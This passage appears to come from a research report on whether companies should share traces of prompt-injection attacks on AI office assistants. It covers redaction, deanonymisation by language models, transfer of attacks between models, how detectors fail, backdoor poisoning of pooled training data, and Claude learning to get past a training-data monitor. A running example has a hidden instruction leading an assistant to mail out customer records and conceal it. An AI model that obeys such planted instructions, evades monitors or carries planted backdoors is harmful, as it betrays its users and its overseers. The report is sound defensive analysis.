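Heavy redaction does little harm when the recipient only wants to sort documents. Saha and colleagues trained programs to predict from court documents whether a state had violated human rights. The best program scored 0.86 on the original text and between 0.84 and 0.86 on text with names, dates, places and organizations removed. An exchange could probably use heavily redacted traces to count types of incident, since counting doesn't require knowing which step led to which.

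### Replacements that keep their shape

*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) shows how much the form of a replacement matters. The software runs on the user's computer and replaces private details before they reach the model provider. It turns the path `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` into `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`, which still shows the kind of folder and file. It replaces a password or access token with a random one in the same format. A table on the computer maps each replacement back to the original when a tool needs it.

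In synthetic traces with 9,229 file paths, the software removed all 20,814 characters that the researchers marked as sensitive. It also hid all 852 planted credentials. A method that used labels such as "API_KEY" leaked 23.5% of them, because someone could reassemble credentials that appeared in pieces. With four different models, agents completed 89.5% to 100% of 200 tasks using the rewritten text, compared with 2.5% using generic redaction.

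The wholesaler could borrow the idea, but the results don't carry over directly. The agent has the table and gets the real values back, whereas another developer would have only the replacements. Xia and Park call the system a step short of full anonymization and didn't test it against a capable attacker trying to infer the missing values from context. A competitor may learn a lot from the word "legal" in the path, even if it's harmless for a model provider to see it.

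*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) goes further and replaces personal details with realistic false ones. A language model that tried to recover the originals from 100 altered messages found none, compared with 1.53% of the values when the messages contained placeholders. Realistic replacements also make it harder to spot a real name that the software missed. But if the recipient of an incident report can't tell which details are false, they might block an innocent person's address or investigate a company that doesn't exist. The wholesaler should mark its replacements and leave the attacker's real address unchanged.

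### Identifying people after their names are gone

Jathanna tested whether a model could recover a missing value. An attacker may not need that value, because a job, a project and a date can be enough to find someone on the web.

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about people's use of AI at work, after removing details that identified the interviewees. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used ordinary models with web search to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) judged that their agent had correctly identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same collection, although nobody outside Anthropic can be certain of the matches.

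Lermen and colleagues also tested people whose identities they knew. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, summarized what each had written, and removed names and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly identified 226 of them and misidentified 25, for $1 to $4 per person. Those users hadn't tried to hide, so they were probably easier to find than most.

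Agent users also reveal clues to their identities across many separate conversations. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) masked the names, e-mail addresses and file paths in 30 ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people. An agent with web search combined the remaining clues and correctly named one member of the group.

A model can also identify people without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables with one person in common and asked an ordinary business question about them. Claude 4.5 linked the person's records in 70% to 80% of the tests and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. An analyst at an exchange who asks an AI tool only to explain an incident might therefore also get a customer's name.

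*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) compares several defenses. Wen and Li generated 822 interviews from public information about real people, so they knew who each interview was about. They then tested the defenses on 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 model setups had identified the person.

| Treatment | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names and similar details | 62.0% |
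| The same, followed by paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Removal of passages that helped earlier attackers | 35.1% |
| False details in place of true ones | 34.2% |
| An instruction to the attacking model to respect privacy | 21.6% |

After Presidio masked the names, at least one setup still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, because a phrase that combines someone's role, project and dates may contain no name. False details worked better, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. The instruction in the last row doesn't work against an attacker who can delete it.

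These figures would greatly overstate the risk for a clerk who typed one request about an invoice, because Wen and Li chose people who had described themselves publicly and had them talk about their work for eight rounds. Duan and colleagues' experiment with tool calls is closer to this case and found only a modest leak, although its users were synthetic and couldn't be found on the web.

The company may be easier to identify than the clerk. A trace that mentions tiles, a particular supplier and an invoice layout might fit only a few wholesalers, and only two or three people might file invoices at one of them. The exporter should therefore disguise the company's trade and suppliers, even though these aren't personal data by themselves.

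Whoever releases a trace also has to consider future attackers, because they can't take the trace back. On the 143 unprotected interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 identified 42% of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting.

### Cleaning the invoice run

Together, these experiments suggest that the wholesaler could export the hostile message and the decisions that followed from it, and replace most of the rest with comparison facts.

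| Step | What the export would contain |
|---|---|
| 1 | "The standing instructions don't restrict where the assistant may send files" |
| 2 and 10 | The request and the final message, with a pseudonym for the clerk |
| 3 | The mailbox search, with a label in place of the access token |
| 4 | "A message from a known supplier, with an invoice" |
| 5 | The stranger's message in full, including the white text |
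| 6 | The assistant's reasoning, with the same pseudonym for the clerk |
| 7 | "A file with more than 100 customer records" |
| 8 | The stranger's real address, and "the attachment is the whole file from step 7" |
| 9 | "The invoice went to a permitted folder" |

Step 8 should also note that the address first appears in step 5 and that the company had never written to it before. The recipient can then trace the theft back to the message without seeing any customer's details. The exporter has to remove the exact number of customers because someone who knows that a certain wholesaler has 212 could identify that wholesaler, just as the row counts identified customers in the benchmark. It also has to clean the copies in later requests to the model.

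Another developer could still build a test from this export, but the test would lack the wholesaler's exact standing instructions. If the developer's assistant ignores the message, the developer will have to ask the wholesaler another question or try several sets of its own instructions.

### When the attacker's text contains the victim's data

The export keeps what the attacker wrote and removes what came from the user. This rule works for the stranger's message because it mentions nobody. The rule is harder to apply to a message that names the clerk and carries the IT manager's signature.

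Deleting the two names could spoil the evidence, because a familiar signature may be what made the instruction look like office procedure. The wholesaler could instead give the clerk and the manager invented names and use them throughout the trace. It should then test the altered message on its own assistant several times. If the attack still works about as often as before, the names probably didn't matter or the invented ones have the same effect.

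The outgoing e-mail is harder to redact because the assistant wrote it on the attacker's orders, but it contains the customers' data. A payload could also tell the assistant to encode the list, split it across several messages or hide it in a web address. A search for names could then miss it, as redaction missed the encoded e-mail addresses in the benchmark.

A safer approach is to treat everything the assistant wrote after opening the customer file as private until somebody has checked it. In the invoice run, this would hold back little evidence, because the payload and the reasoning in steps 5 and 6 came before the assistant opened the file. It would hold back much more if the assistant had opened the file for a legitimate purpose earlier in the session and then encountered the payload.

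The attacker's own messages can also contain stolen data. Suppose the stranger replies to the assistant and quotes twenty customers from the list. An exporter who keeps every hostile message intact would then publish those customers' details. An attacker who knew about this rule might quote them on purpose to make the trace too dangerous to share. The stranger's address may also identify an innocent person whose account the attacker has taken over.

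Besides identifying who wrote each passage, the exporter therefore has to compare the attacker's text with the company's lists of customers and staff and replace any matches. A person should also read the result, because a remark such as "the only hotel that buys porcelain" can identify a customer without matching any list. For a payload of a few lines, this takes a few minutes, and the cleaned message is probably safe to share. The evidence so far doesn't justify the same confidence for a long run with encoded output.

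### A test that would settle the point

None of these experiments combined a prompt injection, a recipient who has to stop the next attack, and an adversary who can search the web. In a suitable test, volunteers with ordinary public profiles would use AI office assistants for a few weeks, and researchers would attack the assistants with the volunteers' consent. Some payloads would mention nobody, some would name the victim, and some would make the assistant encode the stolen data or split it up.

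The researchers would export each run raw, with pattern redaction, with pseudonyms, and in the mixed form proposed for the wholesaler. Developers who hadn't seen the run would have to find the message that started the attack, reproduce the attack on a different assistant, and change that assistant's defenses. The researchers would then score the share of new payloads of the same kind that fail and the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant still completes. A second group would use the same exports to try to identify the volunteers and anyone whose data the assistant had handled. This group would have web search and information that a competitor or customer might know, such as the number of records in a file.

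The test would need many different people, and repeated runs with the same people wouldn't replace them. If the second group identifies none of *n* unrelated people, the true identification rate *p* could still be as high as roughly 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, which comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. With 300 people, that limit is about 1%. The 240 runs in *Where the Evidence Lives* came in 30 groups that each had one requested customer, so even if none of those customers were identified, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

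The researchers should decide beforehand what would count as success. Companies could reasonably share cleaned traces if the mixed export lets developers stop almost as many new attacks as the raw trace does, and the second group identifies nobody, even from payloads that named their victims. If developers do just as well with only the payload and a few comparison facts, companies would have little reason to release the rest of the trace.

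## Whether one developer's attack records protect another

A cleaned export is worth producing only if it protects somebody else. Suppose the wholesaler sends its export to a hospital that also runs an AI office assistant. The export will help only if three conditions hold. The hospital must face the same attack or a close variant. The attack must work on the hospital's assistant, which may use a different model. And the hospital must be able to turn the export into a defense that stops the next message, which may be worded differently. The evidence for these conditions comes from different sources.

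### How often the same attack turns up elsewhere

Public crawls can't show how often the same payload reaches several companies' mailboxes. The closest measurements are of ordinary threat feeds, the lists of hostile addresses, domains and files that companies buy or exchange. *Reading the Tea leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared public and commercial feeds and concluded that they had significant limitations for their stated purposes.

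A year later, *A different cup of TI?* compared the feeds of two leading vendors with each other and with four large free feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for the 22 attackers that both vendors claimed to track, their indicators overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% on average. When an indicator did appear in both vendors' feeds, one vendor listed it about a month after the other.

Low overlap has two possible explanations. Each vendor may see only a small part of what an attacker does, so members of an exchange would gain a lot from each other's reports. Or attackers may use different addresses against different victims, so the reports would be new but useless, because the addresses wouldn't turn up again. Arpaci and colleagues cite an estimate that most attacks on institutions reach a second one within a day, which supports the first explanation. It also suggests that a month's delay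 is far too long.

Sharing seems to help most when the attacks are new. *Helping hands* (Bouwman and Le Pochat, 2022) studied a community that exchanged threat data during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of the domains on the community's blocklist when it listed them, but only 25.1% of the domains related to COVID-19. Attacks on agents may similarly go undetected, since few companies look for them yet. But these figures don't show how much protection the blocklist gave, because some of the domains that only the community listed may have been harmless and reported by mistake.

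Little research addresses this question, even for ordinary cyber threats. Jin, Kim and colleagues, in *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024), collected about 6 million pieces of STIX data from public sources and noted that few studies had examined how well shared data mitigates attacks. Buyers of threat data don't seem to measure this either. In 14 interviews for *A different cup of TI?*, security professionals who used paid feeds cared less about coverage than about saving their analysts' time. By that standard, forty cleaned traces would be of little use to a hospital that has no analyst.

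The overlap figures apply well to the stranger's address, which is an ordinary indicator. They are much less informative about the hidden instruction, because an attacker can reuse a trick in different words and an exact comparison would miss it. The templates that Khodayari and colleagues found on public webpages suggest such reuse. A contest in which people attacked agents gives better evidence of how widely one trick can be reused.

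### Whether an attack on one model works on another

The security company Gray Swan AI ran the contest with several AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Each attacker controlled one piece of outside content, such as an e-mail. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. The theft at the wholesaler was of this kind, since the clerk saw only a message that the invoice was filed.

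Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could read the agent's conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for. A stranger writing to the wholesaler would have to guess both, so these rates are not estimates of everyday risk.

The researchers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The share that succeeded ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B and depended heavily on which model the attack had originally worked against.

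| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | at least 50% when repeated | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | more than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

An attack that beats a well-defended model is therefore a serious warning to everyone, while one that beats a weak model matters mostly to users of other weak models. The value of the wholesaler's export depends on which model its assistant used, so it is worth including the model's name and version.

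Some of the transfer may come from the participants rather than the models, because people who found an attack on one model could adapt it for the next. The repeated attacks also didn't always work again on the same model, so a hospital that tries the stranger's message once and sees its assistant ignore it has learned little. If an attack works half the time, a single trial has a 50% chance of missing it, but five independent trials have only about a 3% chance of all missing it.

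Attack records also become less useful as developers release new models. Of the collected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model wasn't in the contest, but the old records still revealed some of its weaknesses.

These trials changed the model but kept the agent's task the same. The hospital's assistant has different tools and instructions, so it matters whether an attack carries over between tasks. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of successful attacks that differed only slightly in wording. The largest group had 63 attacks and covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. All 63 told the agent that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. One participant wrote all of them, so the group's size partly reflects that person's persistence, but a criminal with a list of targets would also be persistent.

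This reuse had limits. The researchers ranked attack techniques separately for agents that call tools, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer screen, and only one technique made the top three for more than one kind of agent. So an export from an office assistant will probably help the makers of other office assistants more than the makers of coding agents.

The organizers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on models that anyone can download. The British and American government institutes received every attack, and the public received 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model. This keeps the most dangerous attacks from circulating, but the transfer rates suggest that it also withholds the most useful ones. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, yet Anthropic's competitors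 don't receive them.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the contest several times through August 2026. It also set up a three-week contest against agents as companies deploy them, including the surrounding software. That contest could show whether attacks carry over between products as well as between models.

### Whether a defense built from known attacks stops new ones

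To use the wholesaler's record automatically, the hospital can train a detector, a program that reads incoming text and estimates whether it contains an attack. Researchers usually train detectors on part of each collection of texts and test them on the rest. In the hospital's case, this would test whether it could recognize further messages from the same stranger.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, added a harder test using 18 collections of attacks and harmless texts, about 105,000 texts in all. Fomin trained a detector on all but one collection, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each collection. The detector used the internal activity of a language model as the model read each text. In the usual test, the detector rated a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless text 99.6% of the time. In the harder test, this fell to 91.2%, and the drop was larger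 with two of the other three language models Fomin tried.

The average hides large differences between collections. Several of them resemble the contents of an office mailbox.

| Collection left out of training | Contents | Texts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in tool results | 98.9% |
| LLMail | Attacks on an e-mail assistant | 71.4% |
| BIPIA | Mostly instructions hidden in e-mails and other documents | 63.1% |
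| Enron | Ordinary business e-mail | 82.6% |
| Dolly | Harmless questions and requests | 99.6% |

The Enron result would probably bother a company most. A detector trained on some Enron messages judged 99.2% of the others correctly, which would mean one or two false alarms a day in an office that receives 200 ordinary messages. Without that training, the detector would raise about 35 a day, and staff would soon ignore the alarms or turn it off.

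Fomin attributes the gap to detectors partly learning to recognize the collection instead of the attack. A separate program correctly identified a text's collection from the same internal activity 89% of the time. Several collections contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so recognizing the collection often reveals whether a text is an attack. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

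A pool of cleaned traces could easily have the same fault. If every attack carries an exchange's labels and placeholders, and every harmless example comes from the hospital's own mail, a detector can do well in tests by spotting the labels. To prevent this, the hospital would need harmless texts in the exchange's format and attacks in the format of its own mail.

A few shared examples can still help a great deal. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), researchers added 24 attacks to a detector's training data. On a test with attacks built from unfamiliar templates, accuracy then rose from 80.6% to 97.6%, and the detector caught every attack. The share of encoded attacks it caught rose from 23.3% to 96.0%. But the detector also began to treat encoding itself as a sign of an attack, and the share of harmless texts encoded the same way that it passed fell from 92.0% to 9.3%.

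Detectors can generalize very well when the new attacks share a narrow goal with the old ones. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its standing instructions. Researchers left out one of four attack families at a time, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks in the missing family, with no false alarms. Attackers targeting an office assistant can have many more goals, so detectors may not generalize as well there.

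Detectors usually rate the attacks they miss as very likely to be safe, so a person who checks only the doubtful cases would see few of them. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set three published detectors to raise about one false alarm per hundred harmless prompts, then tested them on other kinds of text. They missed between 1% and 97% of the attacks, depending on the detector and the text. The average probability of being safe that they gave the missed attacks was at least 99%.

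Biswas traced the problem to the detectors' reliance on harmful-sounding words. They reacted to talk of fraud, for example, but much less to a document containing orders for an assistant. The stranger's message to the wholesaler was a dull note on invoice formats, and its instruction read like office routine, so such detectors could well miss it. Biswas also had a program rewrite attacks as innocuous prose, and most of the rewritten attacks went undetected.

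Developers can respond by updating detectors quickly, since attackers will keep changing their wording. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes work from November 2024 on blocking new classes of jailbreak after seeing a few examples. Such methods make fast sharing more valuable, but attackers who know how a defense works can still adjust their attacks until they get through, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed for defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

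The hospital can also use the record without training a model, by making its assistant ask for approval before mailing a file to a new address. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers need to limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling their actions, because training models to resist attacks isn't enough.

### Live payloads in the analyst's hands

An exchange that collects attacks puts them in the same place as the software that reads them. The stranger's message still works after it reaches the exchange. If an analyst asks an AI model to explain the wholesaler's trace, the model will read an instruction to send a file to an outside address and not mention it.

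The consequences could be worse at an exchange than at the wholesaler. An exchange's analysis model might have access to forty companies' traces, and it routinely reads hostile text. If it can also send messages or open web addresses, it has all three parts of the "lethal trifecta". An attacker could write a payload for the exchange rather than for the first victim, perhaps instructing any model that reviews the run to call it harmless.

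Biswas found that a language model used as a detector missed the same kinds of hidden instruction as the three smaller detectors. Unlike them, it was also vulnerable because it can follow instructions in the text it is judging. No one in the experiment attacked an exchange, so this is a general warning about using language models as detectors.

Dziemian and colleagues avoided the problem in their contest by removing the payload before a judging model read the rest of the transcript. An exchange could do the same if exporters mark the hostile span, as the wholesaler would in step 5. But the contest organizers always knew where the payload was, and an exporter may overlook a second payload. The organizers also used the method to score attacks, not to measure how well it protects a judge.

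The analysis model would be safer still if it couldn't communicate with the outside and saw only one company's trace at a time. A hijacked model could then give a wrong answer but couldn't send anyone's data away. AgentTriage avoids the danger altogether because its diagnosis doesn't use a language model.

### False reports

A member could report a harmless message as an attack by mistake, or to get a competitor's address blocked. A small number of such reports might do damage. In the experiment with 24 added attacks, the attacks were genuine, and the detector still began to reject most harmless texts in the same form. Someone who wanted to stop hospitals from receiving a supplier's invoices could submit a few dozen fake attacks that look like those invoices.

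The detector went wrong because its training data contained no harmless texts in the disguised forms. An exchange could therefore require a few harmless texts in those forms with every batch of attacks, or write them itself. The published figures show the damage from leaving such texts out, but not how many would be enough.

Recipients can protect themselves more simply by running a new rule on last month's mail before they let it block anything. If it flags 300 messages from a supplier they know, something is wrong with the rule. The mail never leaves the recipient, and the test works even if the exchange hasn't checked the rule. It won't catch a false report about a company the recipient hasn't dealt with.

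The exchange could also wait for a second member to report the same sender. That would stop a false report from a single member, but it brings back the delay that made minimum counts unattractive for new attacks, and one person may control two memberships. A reasonable compromise would be to send the unconfirmed report immediately as a warning and allow automatic blocking only after a second member confirms it.

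### Traces as training data

Developers who receive traces may want to train their models on them. As a precaution, they could first screen the traces and discard any that teach bad behavior. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested a screen of this kind at Anthropic. They had Claude produce training examples meant to make a small model misaligned, meaning that it would behave in ways its developers didn't want. The examples had to pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production, which Claude could practice against.

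Given enough attempts, Claude got past the monitor, mostly by hiding the behavior in fiction and role-play. The game deliberately favored the attacker, and the monitor is only one of several defenses at Anthropic. Still, an exchange that immediately tells contributors whether their traces passed would give them the same chance to practice.

Screening can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated why removing examples with unwanted traits often works poorly. They studied versions of Google's Gemini that had picked up traits such as confusion about dates from the model that wrote their training answers. For some small sets of prompts, leaving the prompts out of training didn't remove the trait, but having a different model write the answers did. A developer who wants to reuse the tasks in shared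 traces could similarly have a model it trusts redo them. This safeguard has some experimental support, though it wasn't tested on traces from hijacked agents.

A batch of traces can even look harmless after a developer has trained a model on it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. A model trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Adding clean data had created a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off.

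This is probably because the poisoned examples always combine the name with the number task, so they don't show which one goes with German. The model links German mainly to the task, which makes up most of the prompt, so the behavior doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show that the task doesn't call for German, so the model links German to the name instead.

Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model. Let *n*ₚ be the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ the number of clean ones, and *q* the similarity between the two kinds of task, from 0 to 1. Training also tends to keep a model close to its original state. This resistance has the same effect as *a* extra examples that show the task without the trait and *c* that show the trigger without it. The share of the trait that then appears with the trigger is

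L = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀)).

With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%, for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. If the added examples are unrelated, *q* is 0 and L stays at 3%.

The effect also occurred with harmful behavior. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria for its tasks, under instructions that told it only to pass the grading script. Under the same instructions, a model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time. The rate was 15.7% when a fifth of the training examples were poisoned and the rest were clean. Under ordinary instructions, the rate stayed at about 4.5%, so a routine safety test would have missed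 the change.

In a pool of traces, the trigger could be anything that appears in only one contributor's records, such as a tool name, a header or an unusual style of placeholder. The other members' ordinary traces would serve as the clean data. Nobody knows how easily this would happen, because the experiments used small models and poison made for the purpose, and number lists are much simpler than agent runs. Teaching the German backdoor took about 500 poisoned lists, but the grading experiment needed fewer than 200 examples.

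Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that identify the source before mixing data, but they haven't tested this as a defense. When they removed the names from all examples in the German experiment, the backdoor disappeared in all nine versions they tried. However, they knew the name was the trigger, and an exchange would have to guess which feature was. The exchange should at least make every exporter use the same labels and pseudonyms, which would also help with privacy. Developers should also test the model trained on the full mixture, using prompts that contain each contributor's distinctive features, because tests of separate batches can miss the effect.

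A developer could avoid these problems by using shared traces only to test its agents, never to train them. But it would also have to avoid training a detector on the traces, because detectors can learn backdoors too. In another of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, a small image classifier that learned from 500 mislabeled digits with a white patch in one corner misread 9.8% of other digits with the patch. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labeled digits without the patch, it misread 60.5%. In a pool of attack records, a hostile member could label attacks containing a certain phrase as harmless, hoping the detector would learn to let the phrase through.

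## Whether companies gain enough to contribute

If the wholesaler sends its export to the hospital, the wholesaler pays to clean the data and the hospital gets the protection. The wholesaler benefits only if other companies send it their records, and they might do that whether or not it contributes. Economists call a company that benefits without contributing a free rider.

### A game with forty developers

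Suppose forty developers belong to an exchange and each has a trace of one attack. Sharing a trace costs its owner $10,000, counting the work of cleaning it, a lawyer's review and the risk of a leak. The other 39 developers gain an average of $1,000 each from receiving it, because a few of them avoid a theft. Each shared trace therefore produces $39,000 of protection for $10,000. The table shows the result for a single developer.

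| | The other 39 share | The other 39 withhold |
|---|---|---|
| It shares | gains $29,000 | loses $10,000 |
| It withholds | gains $39,000 | gains nothing |

Each of the forty developers is $29,000 better off if all of them share than if none do. But each saves $10,000 by withholding its own trace, whatever the others do, so if they all act on that incentive, the exchange will receive no traces.

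The calculation can change if the exchange runs for years. If the others stopped sharing as soon as one member held back, that member would save $10,000 once and lose $29,000 every year afterwards. But the others would have to notice that it was holding back, and a developer that doesn't report an attack looks the same as one that had none. Six firms that know each other well can probably tell who never reports anything, which may help explain why the Frontier Model Forum's exchange works.

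### What sharing does to a company's own spending

The game leaves out what companies spend on their own defenses. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modeled two companies that each choose a security budget. A company that spends *x* while its partner spends *y* tries to minimize

P(*x*, *θy*) × L + *x*,

where L is its loss from a breach, *θ* is the fraction of the partner's security work that the partner passes on, and P is the probability of a breach. P falls as either kind of spending rises, but by less and less.

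In the simplest version, each dollar of work a company receives from its partner replaces a dollar of its own. Suppose each company would spend $100,000 alone, and sharing means giving its partner half of its work.

| Who shares | Company A spends | Company B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Both | $66,667 | $66,667 |
| Only B | $50,000 | $100,000 |

A company that receives nothing has to buy all $100,000 of its protection itself. When both companies share, each spends $66,667 and gains half the value of the other's spending, which again gives it $100,000 worth of protection. In this case, sharing cuts each company's spending by a third without making either one safer.

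Company A can save another $16,667 by withholding, because B must then spend more and A still receives half of it. B now gains nothing by sharing, so even a slight cost would make it stop. Gordon and colleagues conclude that without extra incentives, the only equilibrium (a situation neither company can improve for itself by acting alone) is for both to share nothing. Their model treats sharing as free, so the real incentive to share a trace is probably even weaker.

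In more general versions, sharing can raise or lower security. In one example, a company that starts to receive information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units, and its risk of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The company still gains overall because it saves more than it expects to lose.

These results assume that a company never profits from its competitor's breach and that information from a partner never makes a company's own spending more worthwhile. The second assumption is doubtful for traces. A cleaned trace protects nobody until someone tests the payload on the hospital's assistant and changes a setting, so receiving one may well lead the hospital to spend more. The stranger's address, by contrast, can replace some of the hospital's own research because a mail filter can use it immediately.

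*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful result by accounting for how customers react. In its model, two competitors decide how much to spend on security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Sharing has a cost, because a leaked report of a breach drives customers away. But customers also trust a company more when they know its competitor is helping it prevent breaches. Under these assumptions, a company that shares more leads its competitor to share more and spend more on security. The incentive to share is stronger for large companies, which spread the cost over more sales. It is also stronger when the two products are similar, because greater trust relieves the pressure to cut prices. If one company commits before the other joins, both share more.

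All this depends on how customers react. If a competitor's sharing puts them off, neither company shares anything. Free riding can also return when the cost of security grows with sales. Shared information then lowers the competitor's cost per sale, which lets it undercut the company that helped it. This may apply to agents, since a developer that has a model check every incoming message pays for each check.

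A tile wholesaler may not favor an assistant whose maker exchanges attack records with rivals. It might be more worried that its own traces would end up with strangers. A hospital with a security department is more likely to ask for such an exchange. Neither paper tests its model on data, and both call for studies of what information-sharing organizations do in practice.

### What a trace teaches competitors

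Neither model includes a drawback specific to agents, which is that a trace shows competitors how the work is done. *REDACT* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) measured this drawback with 75 long tasks from seven fields, such as analyzing DNA sequences and calibrating control systems. The tasks came with 154 "skills", packages of instructions and scripts containing the formulas, thresholds and checks a specialist would use.

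An agent with the skills first did the tasks. Other agents, running on six different models, then attempted the same tasks with only its traces to help them. In one setup, an agent wrote a new skill document from the traces. In another, several agents refined such a document from successful and failed runs. In the third, a search tool supplied similar traces as examples. The table shows the average share of each task's steps that the agents got right.

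| What the agent had | Steps right | Share of the skills' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 68.0% | 0% |
| The original skills | 76.5% | 100% |
| Raw traces | 71.8% to 73.7% | 44.7% to 67.1% |
| Traces rewritten by RedAct | 65.5% to 67.5% | below zero |

The last column gives the improvement over an agent without help as a fraction of the improvement from the original skills. A competitor with the raw traces could therefore get about half to two-thirds of the benefit of the secret files without seeing them.

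RedAct, the researchers' software, has a language model read the skill files and list the secrets in them. A person removes duplicates, and a language model then replaces the steps that reveal those secrets with general descriptions, but keeps the results, the tools used and the order of events. Agents given the rewritten traces did slightly worse than agents given no help. The list is essential, because in a comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, traces rewritten without it still passed on 51.6% of the skills' benefit to an agent that wrote its own skill document. An outside exchange that doesn't know a company's secrets would therefore struggle to remove them.

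Rewriting the traces protects skills less well on the 17 hardest tasks than on average. On these tasks, agents that wrote skill documents from the rewritten traces got 56.1% of the steps right, compared with 51.3% without help and 63.5% with the original skills. They gained 39% of the benefit of the original skills, down from 53% with raw traces. In the other two setups, agents scored below the level without help. But a company's know-how is probably worth most on hard tasks, so a developer has some reason to distrust the average. The rewritten traces still contained 29.4% of the listed secrets.

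RedAct kept between 91.0% and 96.6% of items such as final answers and tool names. Xu and colleagues also had people rate how usable the traces were for an audit. Their ratings are weaker evidence than a test in which someone has to find a fault in the traces, and the tasks were controlled exercises without attackers.

The software can also plant watermarks, which are harmless behaviors that a model learns if a competitor trains it on the traces. The owner gives the suspected model an activation phrase and checks whether the behavior appears. In tests on two small Qwen models, behaviors at fixed points, such as a set action at the start or end of a task, appeared in 93.6% to 100% of runs, with at most 1.9% false alarms. Behaviors tied to a situation, such as a certain phrase after an error, appeared in only 16.4% to 32.2% of runs, with no false alarms. The researchers regard a match as statistical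 evidence rather than proof of ownership. Watermarks also can't detect a competitor who reads a threshold in the trace and copies it.

Watermarks seem a poor fit for an incident exchange. They add actions that the agent never took, which an investigator could mistake for part of the attack. They are also backdoors, though harmless ones, and a developer that trains on pooled traces should be trying to keep backdoors out.

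The wholesaler risks little in this respect, because its export replaces most of the ordinary steps with comparison facts and its invoice rules have little commercial value to others. The company that makes the wholesaler's assistant has much more to lose from sharing a full record.

### The record of a free exchange

Before 2015, American companies had no readily available way to share threat information, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. A 2015 law led to Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which CISA launched in 2016. AIS distributes indicators in STIX format and is free and open to companies, government bodies and foreign partners. CISA spends about $1 million a month to run it.

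Most of these figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG). DHS OIG audits CISA and has followed the program from the start.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | 0.2 million |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
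| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

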